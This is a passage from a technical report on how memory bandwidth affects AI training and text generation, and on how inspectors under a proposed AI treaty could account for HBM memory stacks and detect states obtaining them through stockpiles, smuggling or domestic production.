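Memory bandwidth therefore limits speed whenever a calculation does fewer FLOP per byte than the chip's ratio of peak FLOP/s to bandwidth. This is called the roofline model, after the shape of its graph, in which speed rises with FLOP per byte and then levels off at the chip's peak.

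| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte needed for full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |

The figures for the first three chips come from *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, and the B200's computing speed comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the figure used here, but the chip reaches that speed only if half the weights are zeros in a regular pattern.

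*Compression Trinity* (2026) describes a shift towards chips that need more and more FLOP per byte. The requirement rose between the A100 and the H100, but the H200 reversed much of that increase, and the B200's requirement is still slightly below the H100's.

As in the offloading calculation, each 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes and needs 2 FLOP per token, so the number of FLOP per byte is roughly the number of tokens processed each time the weights are read. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online book *How To Scale Your Model*, therefore concludes that an H100 needs to process about 300 tokens at a time to run at full speed.

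### Why pretraining gains little

The example model needs about 9,200 tokens at a time on an H100, more than an ordinary model would, because it uses only 3.2% of its weights for each token. Pretraining easily provides that many. Kimi K2's batches had 67 million tokens, so even a thousandth of a batch is enough.

Extra bandwidth would probably speed up training slightly, because small operations inside each layer and the optimiser are limited by how fast memory can be read and written. The optimiser does very little arithmetic on each value it reads. But an H100 can read and rewrite all of its HBM in about 0.05 seconds, while 880 H100s need about 37 seconds to train the example model on a batch of 67 million tokens.

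The H200 and H100 differ only in their memory, so comparing them would be a good test. IT-Online reports that the H200 was up to 47% faster in its debut in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark. That is the best result from a set of different tests, so it is weak evidence of the speedup in pretraining a large language model. It also exceeds the 43% difference in bandwidth, which suggests that the H200's extra memory capacity helped too.

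### Generating text one token at a time

A model generates a response one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous ones. The chips read the weights again for every token. They also read the KV cache (key-value cache), which holds attention results for earlier tokens so the chips don't have to recalculate them. With a single response and 16-bit weights, the chips do about 1 FLOP per byte they read, while an H100 has to do 295 to reach its full computing speed.

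Developers improve this by generating many responses at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each. But every response has its own KV cache, which the chips still have to read separately. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the resulting upper bound, as long as memory remains the limit:

tokens per second = responses × total bandwidth / (weights + responses × cache per response)

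At 8 bits per weight, the example model takes up 1 terabyte. A single token needs only about 32 gigabytes of that, but different responses use different experts. Kimi K2, for example, uses 8 of 384 experts for each token. If it picked them at random, a batch of 100 responses would need about 88% of the experts in each step. With large batches, the chips therefore read nearly the whole model in each step.

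The next table shows the smallest clusters that can hold these weights. It assumes that each response has a 1-gigabyte cache (10,000 tokens at 100 kilobytes each) and that the chips read every weight in each step.

| Cluster | HBM left for caches (GB) | Total bandwidth (TB/s) | Responses at once | Upper bound (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 H100s | 40 | 43.6 | 40 | 1,700 |
| 8 H200s | 128 | 38.4 | 128 | 4,400 |
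| 6 B200s | 152 | 48 | 152 | 6,300 |
| 4 B300s | 152 | 32 | 152 | 4,200 |
| 4 Rubins | 152 | 76.8 | 152 | 10,100 |

The 8 H200s have less total bandwidth than the 13 H100s but a much higher upper bound, because they have room for three times as many responses. The table exaggerates this difference, because forty responses would use only about 57% of the experts, which raises the H100 figure to about 2,900. The four Rubins can hold no more than the four B300s, so their advantage comes entirely from faster memory.

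None of these clusters comes close to the limit set by computing speed. With 8-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, H100s would have to generate about 4,600 responses at once to reach it, and the caches for those responses would take up 4.6 terabytes.

These results depend heavily on the size of the cache. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 needs 2.1 gigabytes of cache for 4,000 tokens and would need 69 gigabytes for 128,000, five times the size of its weights. Newer designs store less per token. In a worked example from *How To Scale Your Model*, a cache one-fifth the size lets the same eight Google chips handle 64 responses instead of 16 and raises the upper bound from 788 to 3,757 tokens per second.

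Real systems are slower than these bounds. *Inference Arithmetic* reports that they reach 20 to 50% of the theoretical peak.

### The H200 compared with the H100

The H200 has 43% more bandwidth than the H100 and 76% more capacity. With the same number of chips, the bandwidth alone should make it up to 1.43 times as fast at generating text. The extra capacity adds to this when a model barely fits, as the formula shows for the example:

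| Chips | H100s (tokens per second) | H200s (tokens per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11,700 | 42,800 | 3.6 |
| 32 | 65,300 | 119,600 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 172,500 | 273,200 | 1.6 |

On 16 H100s, the weights take up 78% of the HBM, which leaves room for 280 responses. Sixteen H200s have room for 1,256. In larger clusters the weights take up a small share of the memory on either chip, and the ratio falls towards 1.43.

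Published measurements show a similar pattern. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, fits easily in memory. *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the H200 ran it about 45% faster than the H100, close to the difference in bandwidth. Better software later closed most of that gap, and XPU.pub found the H200 only 6% ahead of a newer H100 result on the same model. Nvidia claims the H200 is 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on Llama 2 and 1.6 times as fast on GPT-3, in tests where the H200 ran two to four times as many responses at once.

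The gap is much larger for DeepSeek-R1. At 45 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 739 tokens per second per H100 and 1,773 per H200, a ratio of 2.4. At 71 tokens a second per user, the ratio was 3.5. Memory capacity probably explains much of the gap. DeepSeek V3, which R1 is based on, has roughly 700 billion parameters, according to the blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026). At 8 bits each, they take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which is too much for a standard board of eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes, but fits on eight H200s.

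The B200 differs even more from the H100. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison* shows it generating 7 to 10 times as many tokens per second, although its 16-bit arithmetic is only 2.3 times as fast. Nvidia reports that the B200's generation of chips was 2.2 times as fast as the H100's generation in pretraining. Software, networks and lower-precision arithmetic also affect such comparisons, so faster memory doesn't account for all of the gain in text generation.

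### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the better answers more likely. Because this changes the weights, the model has to generate new answers for the next update.

Generation often takes most of the running time, even though it is a small part of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the total if a developer trains once on every token generated.

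The share of training time spent generating answers depends mostly on how long the answers are. In tests with small models, generation took at least 50% of the time in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), 65% on average in *SRT* (2026) and 58 to 71% in *EfficientRollout* (2026). *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation used 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. With the same maximum length, *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a maths model, both with 32 billion parameters. With a maximum of 32,000 tokens, the share exceeded 95%.

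Generation can take less than half of the training time when answers are short. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters in two stages. Generation took 23% of the time in the short first stage and 87% in the second, when answers averaged about 3,700 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 49% of the time on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning. It notes that the share also depends on model size, the type of task and the design of the software.

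A few very long answers can hold up an entire batch, so chips don't spend all of this time reading memory at full speed. In one *EfficientRollout* test, 99% of the answers were finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. He et al. found that the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation stage. Extra capacity can't speed up the last few answers, but higher bandwidth can still produce each of their tokens sooner.

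Software can also reduce dependence on memory bandwidth. He et al. guess several upcoming tokens from the model's earlier answers to the same problem and have the model check them all in one pass, so reading the weights and cache once can produce several tokens. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast.

A rough estimate of what H200s would do for reinforcement learning needs only the share of time spent on generation and the gain in generation speed:

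overall gain = 1 / (1 − share + share / generation gain)

| Share of time on H100s | Generation 1.43 times as fast | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The estimate assumes that only generation gets faster. For a large model that barely fits on the H100s, H200s could plausibly double the speed of reinforcement learning with no increase in FLOP/s. For a smaller model, or with the software improvements in the later Llama 2 test, the gain could be much smaller.

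### The world's supply of bandwidth

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to that of about 15 million H200s, and that the total is growing 4.1-fold a year. It uses this total as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to run AI models, since bandwidth often limits text generation.

Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped each quarter by the bandwidth of each type. The hardest part was separating the H100 from the H200, because Nvidia reports their sales together. Epoch AI modelled the changeover from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six pieces of public evidence, including reports on when H200 deliveries began and how many Nvidia had sold.

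Epoch AI's 90% ranges are 68 to 75 million terabytes per second for total bandwidth and 4.0 to 4.5 for the yearly growth factor. These ranges come from a test that varied which version of each chip was sold, so they probably understate the uncertainty. The specifications for Huawei's chips and some of Amazon's are estimates. The data cover the five largest chip designers and count all chips shipped, including those not yet installed or already retired.

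Most of the growth in total bandwidth must come from using more chips. Bandwidth per chip rose about 45% a year between the second A100 and Rubin, so for the total to grow 4.1-fold a year, the number of chips must have grown nearly threefold a year.

### Clusters with the same FLOP/s

Sixteen H200s count as only 16 H100-equivalents, but with the example model they could generate several times as much text as 16 H100s.

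Chips with slow logic dies and fast memory would make the error larger. *GQLA* (2026) describes the H20-3e, a chip subject to export restrictions. It has more bandwidth than the H800, the Chinese version of the H100, but only about a seventh of the computing speed, so it can run at full speed with only about 31 FLOP per byte. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow roughly 110 of these chips. Together they would have about 500 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 54 for 16 H100s.

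Those chips would pretrain a model no faster than the 16 H100s, so FLOP/s remain the right measure for pretraining. But the chips could take over the generation stage of reinforcement learning. He et al. already use separate chips for generation and for updating the model, and a developer could use a different type of chip for each.

An agreement that also aims to limit reinforcement learning would therefore need to record HBM capacity and bandwidth alongside FLOP/s. For most chips, inspectors could take these figures from the makers' datasheets once they know which ones a site has. For Huawei's chips and some of Amazon's, inspectors would need measurements or better information than Epoch AI had.

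## Who makes HBM, and could inspectors account for every stack?

Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM, so inspectors would know which factories to visit. If they counted scrap as carefully as finished stacks, they could probably notice the loss of 1% of a year's output. But just 448 stacks have enough memory to hold the 1-trillion-parameter example during training, and inspectors would probably miss a loss that small unless every stack had its own readable number.

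### From wafer to accelerator

HBM starts on the same production lines as the DRAM in servers and PCs, as Jishnu and Ansari point out in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (2026). Factories print the memory dies on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across. A finished stack measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, according to Epoch AI. If each die is the same size as the stack, a wafer fits at most about 580 dies, and defects and wasted space at the edge reduce that number.

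Patel and colleagues describe how the maker turns a DRAM wafer into an HBM wafer. The maker etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal to form the through-silicon vias. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds down the back until the vias are exposed, and adds tiny metal bumps to both sides so that each die can connect to its neighbours. The top die needs no vias and has bumps on only one side, so a 12-die stack contains 11 dies with vias and one without.

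The tools for making vias are the main limit on how quickly a maker can switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Inspectors could start their count when the vias are made, because any earlier they would mostly be counting other products. TrendForce expected HBM to make up only 10% of DRAM output in 2025, measured in bits, according to TelecomLead's *HBM to double DRAM share by 2025 amid oversupply concerns*.

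Next, the maker cuts the wafers into dies and stacks them on a base die. SK hynix forms the joints of many stacks in one heating step and fills the gaps in one moulding step. Samsung and Micron bond each layer separately, using heat and pressure. If each bond succeeded 99% of the time, for example, about 8% of 8-die stacks (1 − 0.99⁸) and 11% of 12-die stacks (1 − 0.99¹²) would fail. Patel and colleagues write that all three makers lose a larger share of HBM than of ordinary memory, and suspect that the wafer steps cause more of the losses than the stacking does.

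Every stack has exactly one base die, so inspectors can use base dies to check the number of stacks. In HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, the base die mostly passes signals through. SK hynix and Samsung are working with foundries (factories that make logic chips) on more complex base dies for HBM4, according to TrendForce (2025). If an outside foundry such as TSMC supplies the base dies, its delivery records give inspectors an upper limit on the number of stacks without relying on the memory maker's records.

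After testing, the stacks go to an advanced packaging plant. TSMC does most of this work. Epoch AI assumes that about eight weeks pass between packaging and the sale of the finished accelerator. If packaging fails, the plant discards the stacks along with the logic dies. Epoch AI puts the success rate at 95 to 99% for TSMC's established method and somewhat lower for the newer method used for Blackwell.

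| Step | Who does it | What inspectors could count | What becomes scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers | Memory makers | Wafers started and finished | Defective dies |
| Vias and bumps | Memory makers | Wafers entering and leaving the via tools | Dies with bad vias or bumps |
| Thinning | Memory makers | Wafers in and out | Warped or broken dies |
| Base dies | Memory makers or a foundry | Base dies, one per stack | Defective base dies |
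| Stacking | Memory makers | Dies in, stacks out | Whole stacks |
| Final test | Memory makers | Stacks that pass | Stacks that fail |
| Shipment | Memory makers and their customers | Stacks sent and received | Very little |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Stacks in, accelerators out | All the stacks in a failed package |

### Makers, plants and customers

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers in February 2026. Chinese companies make at least part of the rest. TrendForce (2025) projected that SK hynix would ship 59% of all HBM in 2025. TrendForce (2026) expected SK hynix to keep a dominant share in 2026 because it had already secured contracts.

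Freed and colleagues write that the most complex manufacturing takes place in a handful of facilities in East Asia. One of the oldest is SK hynix's plant in Icheon, South Korea, where high-volume production began in 2015, according to AI Frontiers.

The number of sites will probably grow. CSIS reports that SK hynix and Samsung each plan two new memory facilities in South Korea, in addition to Micron's two in Idaho. SK hynix is also building an HBM packaging plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, which should start mass production in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, according to EnkiAI's *SK Hynix DRAM Capacity, $26.5 B IPO Funds $3.87 B Indiana Plant*. Even so, inspectors would have far fewer factories to watch than data centres.

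Market analysts already follow the industry closely. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* covers each maker's output, its capacity for making vias, and its new packaging and testing facilities. Inspectors could compare these estimates with the makers' declarations, though an outside estimate is unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal a loss of 1%.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM supply in 2025, measured by value. Using a later methodology, it estimates that they accounted for about 90% of a $35 billion market, including 69% for Nvidia alone. Their combined share was about 66% in 2024. It rose partly because Nvidia's newer chips have more memory and partly because American export restrictions sharply reduced Chinese purchases.

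Some of the remaining 10% also goes into AI chips, because other companies design them too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes HBM as made almost exclusively for AI. An inspectorate could therefore ask every buyer what its stacks are for without disturbing much business outside AI.

The 90% figure is an estimated share of spending, so the share of stacks could be somewhat different. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips mainly from companies' revenue, then multiplies it by the memory on each chip and the price per gigabyte. It is more confident in its yearly totals than in its figures for any single quarter.

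### Proposals to monitor HBM

In their notes to Article VI of a draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that two or three companies dominate HBM. They suggest that inspectors begin by monitoring the production of HBM and logic dies, then monitor packaging, testing and server assembly. If monitoring proved infeasible, one alternative would be to ban the production of new AI chips, which would still require some checks at factories.

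The same notes also describe HBM as a way to recognise AI chips. Some factories make both AI chips and smartphone chips, and a large HBM capacity is one feature that distinguishes the AI chips.

The institute's longer draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, relies on the concentrated supply chain to track new AI chips and prevent smuggling. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors tracking a chip would first locate it, either by checking its owner's declaration in person or by monitoring the factory. They would then watch it with security cameras or with electronics on the chip that report its location.

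The camera method could start immediately and would also work for stacks in a warehouse. The electronic method needs better security, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. It would also be hard to use for loose stacks, which do nothing until they are connected to power and another chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten mention HBM as one of four points where production is concentrated. The others are TSMC's advanced packaging, TSMC's production of logic dies, and ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits. They conclude that authorities could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, or halt production if that failed. Six of the eight proposals they compare include tracking chip production, and three include inspecting chip factories. Their list of policies has no separate entry for HBM.

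Only three companies make HBM, so inspectors would know where to go. How accurately they could count the stacks depends on how much is scrapped, how much is in storage and how good the records are.

### A year of item accounting

Item accounting means checking that every stack produced is somewhere that inspectors can verify. The scheme below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of the proposals:

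stacks made = stacks in declared accelerators + stacks in stores + verified scrap

A stack counts as made when it passes the maker's final test. Stored stacks include those in accelerators still in packaging, and scrapped stacks count as verified only if inspectors have seen them destroyed. Any difference between the number of stacks made and the number accounted for is a loss that someone has to explain. The count covers only stacks made after the scheme begins, so earlier stockpiles would need a separate inventory.

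TrendForce forecast in May 2025 that makers would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. A stack with 12 dies of 24 gigabits holds 288 gigabits, so:

30 billion / 288 = 104 million stacks

If all the stacks had eight dies instead, the same output would be 156 million stacks. Makers would therefore have to declare how many stacks of each type they produce, as well as the total capacity.

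Suppose the makers produce 104 million stacks at a steady rate. If accelerators spend eight weeks in packaging and testing, about 16 million stacks are there at the end of the year. Suppose also that 3% of the stacks that complete packaging end up in failed packages, and that 1% of the year's stacks have disappeared. The inspectors would find:

| Where the stacks are | Millions |
|---|---|
| Declared accelerators | 84.4 |
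| Stores and unfinished packages | 16.0 |
| Verified scrap | 2.6 |
| Missing | 1.0 |
| Total made | 104.0 |

The missing 1% of stacks would supply 130,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. If these were as fast as the B300, they would equal about 295,000 H100s, twice as many as are needed to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If output were only 50 million stacks, the missing 1% would be 500,000 stacks, enough for 62,500 accelerators.

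Inspectors would have to visit warehouses as well as factories, because customers buy stacks before they need them and finished accelerators can wait a long time for a buyer. In January 2026, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, about $1.4 billion of that was HBM for AI chips. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

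Accelerators also break. Patel and colleagues write that faulty HBM is the most common cause of failure in data-centre AI chips. An owner could report a working accelerator as broken and move it elsewhere, so inspectors would need to see any accelerator reported as broken before removing it from the count.

### The problem of scrap

False reports of scrap are probably the easiest way to hide a large loss. In the example, 87 million stacks complete packaging during the year. About 0.9 million of them become scrap at Epoch AI's highest success rate, 99%, and about 4.4 million at 95%. A packaging company that achieved 99% but reported 95% could set aside 3.5 million stacks, and its books would still balance. Inspectors would have to count the failed packages themselves and watch them being destroyed.

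Memory makers could hide even more, because most of their losses come before the final test. The table shows how many 12-die stacks they would have to start to finish 104 million.

| Success rate per bond | Stacks started (millions) | Stacks that fail (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 117 | 13 |
| 98% | 133 | 29 |

Suppose the makers achieved 99% but reported 98%. They would start 133 million stacks, declare 104 million finished, and could report about 13 million working stacks as failures. Inspectors who began counting at the final test would miss all of these, but they would catch the discrepancy if they counted base dies, since each base die must end up in a good stack, a failed stack or storage. The three makers might object, because competitors could learn a lot about their costs from yield figures.

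The scheme could also miss an undeclared production line. Equipment records would help inspectors find one, because stacking requires specialised bonding machines. According to Patel and colleagues, the South Korean company Hanmi has a near monopoly on these machines and supplied all of SK hynix's until late 2024. Several competitors are now entering the market, so inspectors would need their records too.

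### How small a loss would matter

Most of the hidden projects discussed so far would need much less than 1% of a year's stacks. The next table assumes that a violator builds B300s with eight stacks each and that the B300 matches the B200's 16-bit speed. The last column gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of discovering the loss.

| Hidden project | B300s | Stacks | Share of a year's output | Random checks |
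|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the example model during training | 56 | 448 | 0.0004% | 700,000 |
| Train the example in 100 days | 390 | 3,120 | 0.003% | 100,000 |
| Have 10,000 H100-equivalents | 4,400 | 35,200 | 0.03% | 8,900 |
| Train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 64,300 | 514,400 | 0.5% | 600 |

The checks work as follows. Suppose the missing stacks still appear in the records, listed in a store or an accelerator where they no longer are. Inspectors pick entries at random and ask to see the stacks. If a share p of the entries is false and they check n of them, then:

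chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 300 random checks are enough to detect a loss of 1%, so random checks could be quite effective against the largest projects. For a cluster just large enough to hold the example model, inspectors would need to check about one stack in 150.

Inspectors could instead record every stack each time it changes hands. At 104 million stacks a year, that is about 285,000 a day, which is feasible with automatic scanners but not by hand. Tracking is easier after packaging, because each accelerator contains eight stacks and the number of objects falls to about 13 million a year.

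Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking doesn't fundamentally break down for small clusters, because inspectors follow each chip individually. They accept that theft during transport becomes a bigger problem when a violator needs fewer chips. Their argument is sound if inspectors can tell every object apart. If inspectors only compare totals, a few hundred missing stacks would go unnoticed among millions of scrapped ones. Random checks also require identifying each stack, since otherwise an owner could show the same one twice.

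### Can inspectors tell one stack from another?

The simplest way to identify a stack would be a number printed on it. Micron laser-engraves a unique number on the top of some of its products to trace them, according to its general guide to part markings, but this isn't evidence that HBM stacks carry such a number. The usual marks on Micron's components, such as the production date and the die version, would be the same on many parts. Inspectors might be unable to read even a unique number once the stack is under an accelerator's cooling plate.

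An electronic number could still be readable at that point. HBM has a separate connection for testing, known by the name of its standard, IEEE 1500. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, every generation through HBM3 has had this connection. Engineers use it to test and repair the wiring, identify the stack's channels and read its temperature. JEDEC's HBM standard describes how the processor beside the stack can use the connection to read test results stored in the stack, and the processor could read an identity number the same way.

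Inspectors probably couldn't plug their own equipment into this connection. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM has only part of the interface that engineers normally use to test chips from outside, and that the stack shares an interposer with another chip. An inspector would most likely have to read the number through the accelerator, using software from the accelerator's designer, such as Nvidia. If the inspected state could change that software, it could also change the number the inspector sees.

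Laboratories can check whether a stack is genuine. For TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, engineers removed a Micron stack from an accelerator and examined it with X-rays and electron microscopes, cutting through it and taking off its layers. They found 12 dies of 24 gigabits each, 36 gigabytes in total, on a base die. Tests like this could expose an empty dummy among declared stacks. But cutting up a stack destroys it, so inspectors could test only a small sample, and the results would not identify the individual stack.

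The most useful record would link each stack's serial number to that of the accelerator containing it. The packaging company could create this record when it mounts the stacks, and inspectors could then track only the accelerator. For this to work, all three makers would have to give every stack a unique number, inspectors would have to be able to read it from the finished accelerator, and it would have to be very difficult to copy onto another stack. It is unclear whether current products meet these conditions. An inspectorate could find out fairly cheaply by buying accelerators with stacks from each maker and trying to read, change and copy the numbers.

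## How could a state obtain HBM, or do without it, outside the count?

A state could use HBM it bought before the count began, take it from finished products, make its own, or build accelerators with another kind of memory. Chinese companies have reportedly done all of these since the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024. The amounts are small compared with world output but far larger than a covert training run would need. A count of new stacks would also miss every accelerator already in use.

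Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 where Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gets the memory for its Ascend accelerators. It gives the number of chips for each source and a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents. The last column splits that total among the sources, using Epoch AI's figure that each of the newer chips equals about half an H100.

| Source of the memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
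|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The total is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the same year, so the controls may well be doing what the United States wanted. An agreement on training would have to meet a much stricter standard, because sites become hard to find below 10,000 H100-equivalents, and even the smallest source in the table supports four times that many.

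### What the December 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), defines HBM by its bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A stack above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre counts as HBM, whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 121 square millimetres, or 6.8 per square millimetre. The bureau wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It chose density over plain bandwidth so that chip designers couldn't escape the rule by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

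Sellers need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other country in a group of 24 that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the restriction also covers Chinese companies abroad, so Huawei can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. It applies to Samsung and SK hynix too, because they make memory with American equipment. The bureau normally refuses a licence if the buyer is Chinese, but normally grants one if a company from elsewhere wants HBM for its own site in China.

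Older HBM, with a density below 3.3, can still go to China without a licence under strict conditions. The rule uses 3.3 only as the limit for this exception, though CSIS gives it as the threshold for the whole control. The chip's designer must buy the stacks directly, and the seller must ship them straight to the packaging plant. Unless the plant's owner is from the United States or a listed partner country, the finished chips must return to the seller, who compares the number of stacks in them with the number shipped. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the seller must resolve the difference before shipping more, or report it to the bureau within 60 days.

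This is a small version of item accounting that already exists in law. But a tolerance of 1% is too loose for an agreement on training. In a shipment of 200,000 stacks, 1% is 2,000 stacks. If each held 8 gigabytes, as in the first A100, together they could hold the training state of the 1-trillion-parameter example.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, clarified parts of the December rule and gave chip factories and packaging companies further procedures for checking orders.

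### Stockpiles

Sellers had until 31 December 2024, four weeks after the announcement, to comply with the HBM restrictions, which American officials had been signalling for nine months. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung beforehand, and that Chinese companies bought 7 million more in the final month.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) also puts the total at 13 million stacks, but attributes 11.4 million to Samsung and the rest to other suppliers. The two accounts may not be independent, because AI Frontiers relies on the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, for another part of its account.

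Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if none failed in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages worked:

| Huawei's stockpile | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Received | 10.4 |
| Used by the end of 2025 | 7.6 |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining stockpile of foreign HBM is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026. It has already lasted longer than Patel and Kourabi's group expected, as they had forecast that it would run out by the end of 2025.

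Even if the stockpile runs out, outsiders could not tell from Huawei's production whether a small part of it had gone elsewhere. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 stacks could hold the example's training state, and the original 13 million could hold 13,000 copies of it.

Anyone with the sales figures could probably have seen the purchases. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly an older model with four HBM stacks each, so they would have used a little over 2 million stacks. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* estimates that Chinese AI chips accounted for about 1% of the world's HBM consumption that year, yet Samsung earned 20% of its HBM revenue in China. This suggests that Chinese customers were buying several times what they used and stockpiling the rest.

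AI Frontiers recommends announcing future controls with as little notice as possible. That could work for a government acting alone, but states would probably negotiate a treaty for months or years, so everyone would know it was coming.

Extending the count to past sales looks more promising. The three large makers know how many stacks they sold and to whom. Inspectors could take several years of sales records, subtract the stacks in accelerators that the buyers can show them, and ask where the rest are. Resales through intermediaries would make this harder, and smuggled stacks could be missing altogether.

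Stockpiled HBM also becomes less useful with age. Huawei's stockpile consists largely of HBM2E, two generations behind HBM3E, and Epoch AI notes that it doesn't fit the company's newer Ascend 950DT. To use it, a state would have to keep making an older accelerator, which would also require logic dies and a packaging plant.

### HBM inside finished products

The December rule does not cover HBM in the same package as a processor if the package's main function is processing. Other American rules already restrict accelerators by speed, but a package with plenty of HBM and a very weak processor could fall outside both sets of rules.

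According to AI Frontiers, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used this gap in late 2024 and early 2025 to supply packages from which Chinese buyers could recover the memory. Patel and colleagues believe this trade has stopped, because the revenue of the companies they identified returned to normal, but they say HBM could still be reaching China from other sources.

Epoch AI's later estimate is also based on revenue. It treats unusually high sales at two distributors as sales of smuggled HBM and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. The 80,000 chips it attributes to smuggling in 2026 would contain about 7.7 million gigabytes, or 0.2% of the world output TrendForce forecast for that year. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, but if it is roughly right, a count accurate only to within 1% would miss all of the smuggled HBM.

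An agreement doesn't need to copy the exclusion that created this gap. Inspectors could count every package with HBM, however weak its processor, and check that buyers still have the packages intact. They would need enough staff, and CSIS notes that the American bureau has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. AI Frontiers suggests rewards for whistleblowers, paid from the penalties on smugglers.

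HBM can also reach China legally inside accelerators. A January 2026 rule lets Nvidia sell up to half as many H200s there as it has sold in the United States. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that this could amount to 1 million chips. They would contain 141 million gigabytes of HBM, about two-thirds as much as the 13 million stockpiled stacks, already attached to fast processors.

The rule sets a maximum, and it is unclear how many H200s Nvidia has delivered under it. The ban on selling separate HBM stacks to China was still in force in November. Under an agreement, exported H200s would be declared accelerators, so inspectors could learn from the seller's records how many to look for. They would still need access to the buyers' data centres to confirm that the chips were there.

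### Production in China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the most likely domestic source of HBM. Forecasts of Chinese output for 2026 have differed widely:

| Source | Date | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | About 2 million stacks, from CXMT |
| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | About 7 million stacks, from all Chinese makers |
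| Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 1 million stacks in Huawei's finished chips |

AI Frontiers writes "7 million (primarily HBM3) dies", but "dies" must mean stacks. It says they would be enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of the packages worked, which matches 7 million stacks (7 million × 0.7 / 8 is about 612,000). Seven million separate dies, in stacks of eight, would be enough for only about 77,000 accelerators at the same yield.

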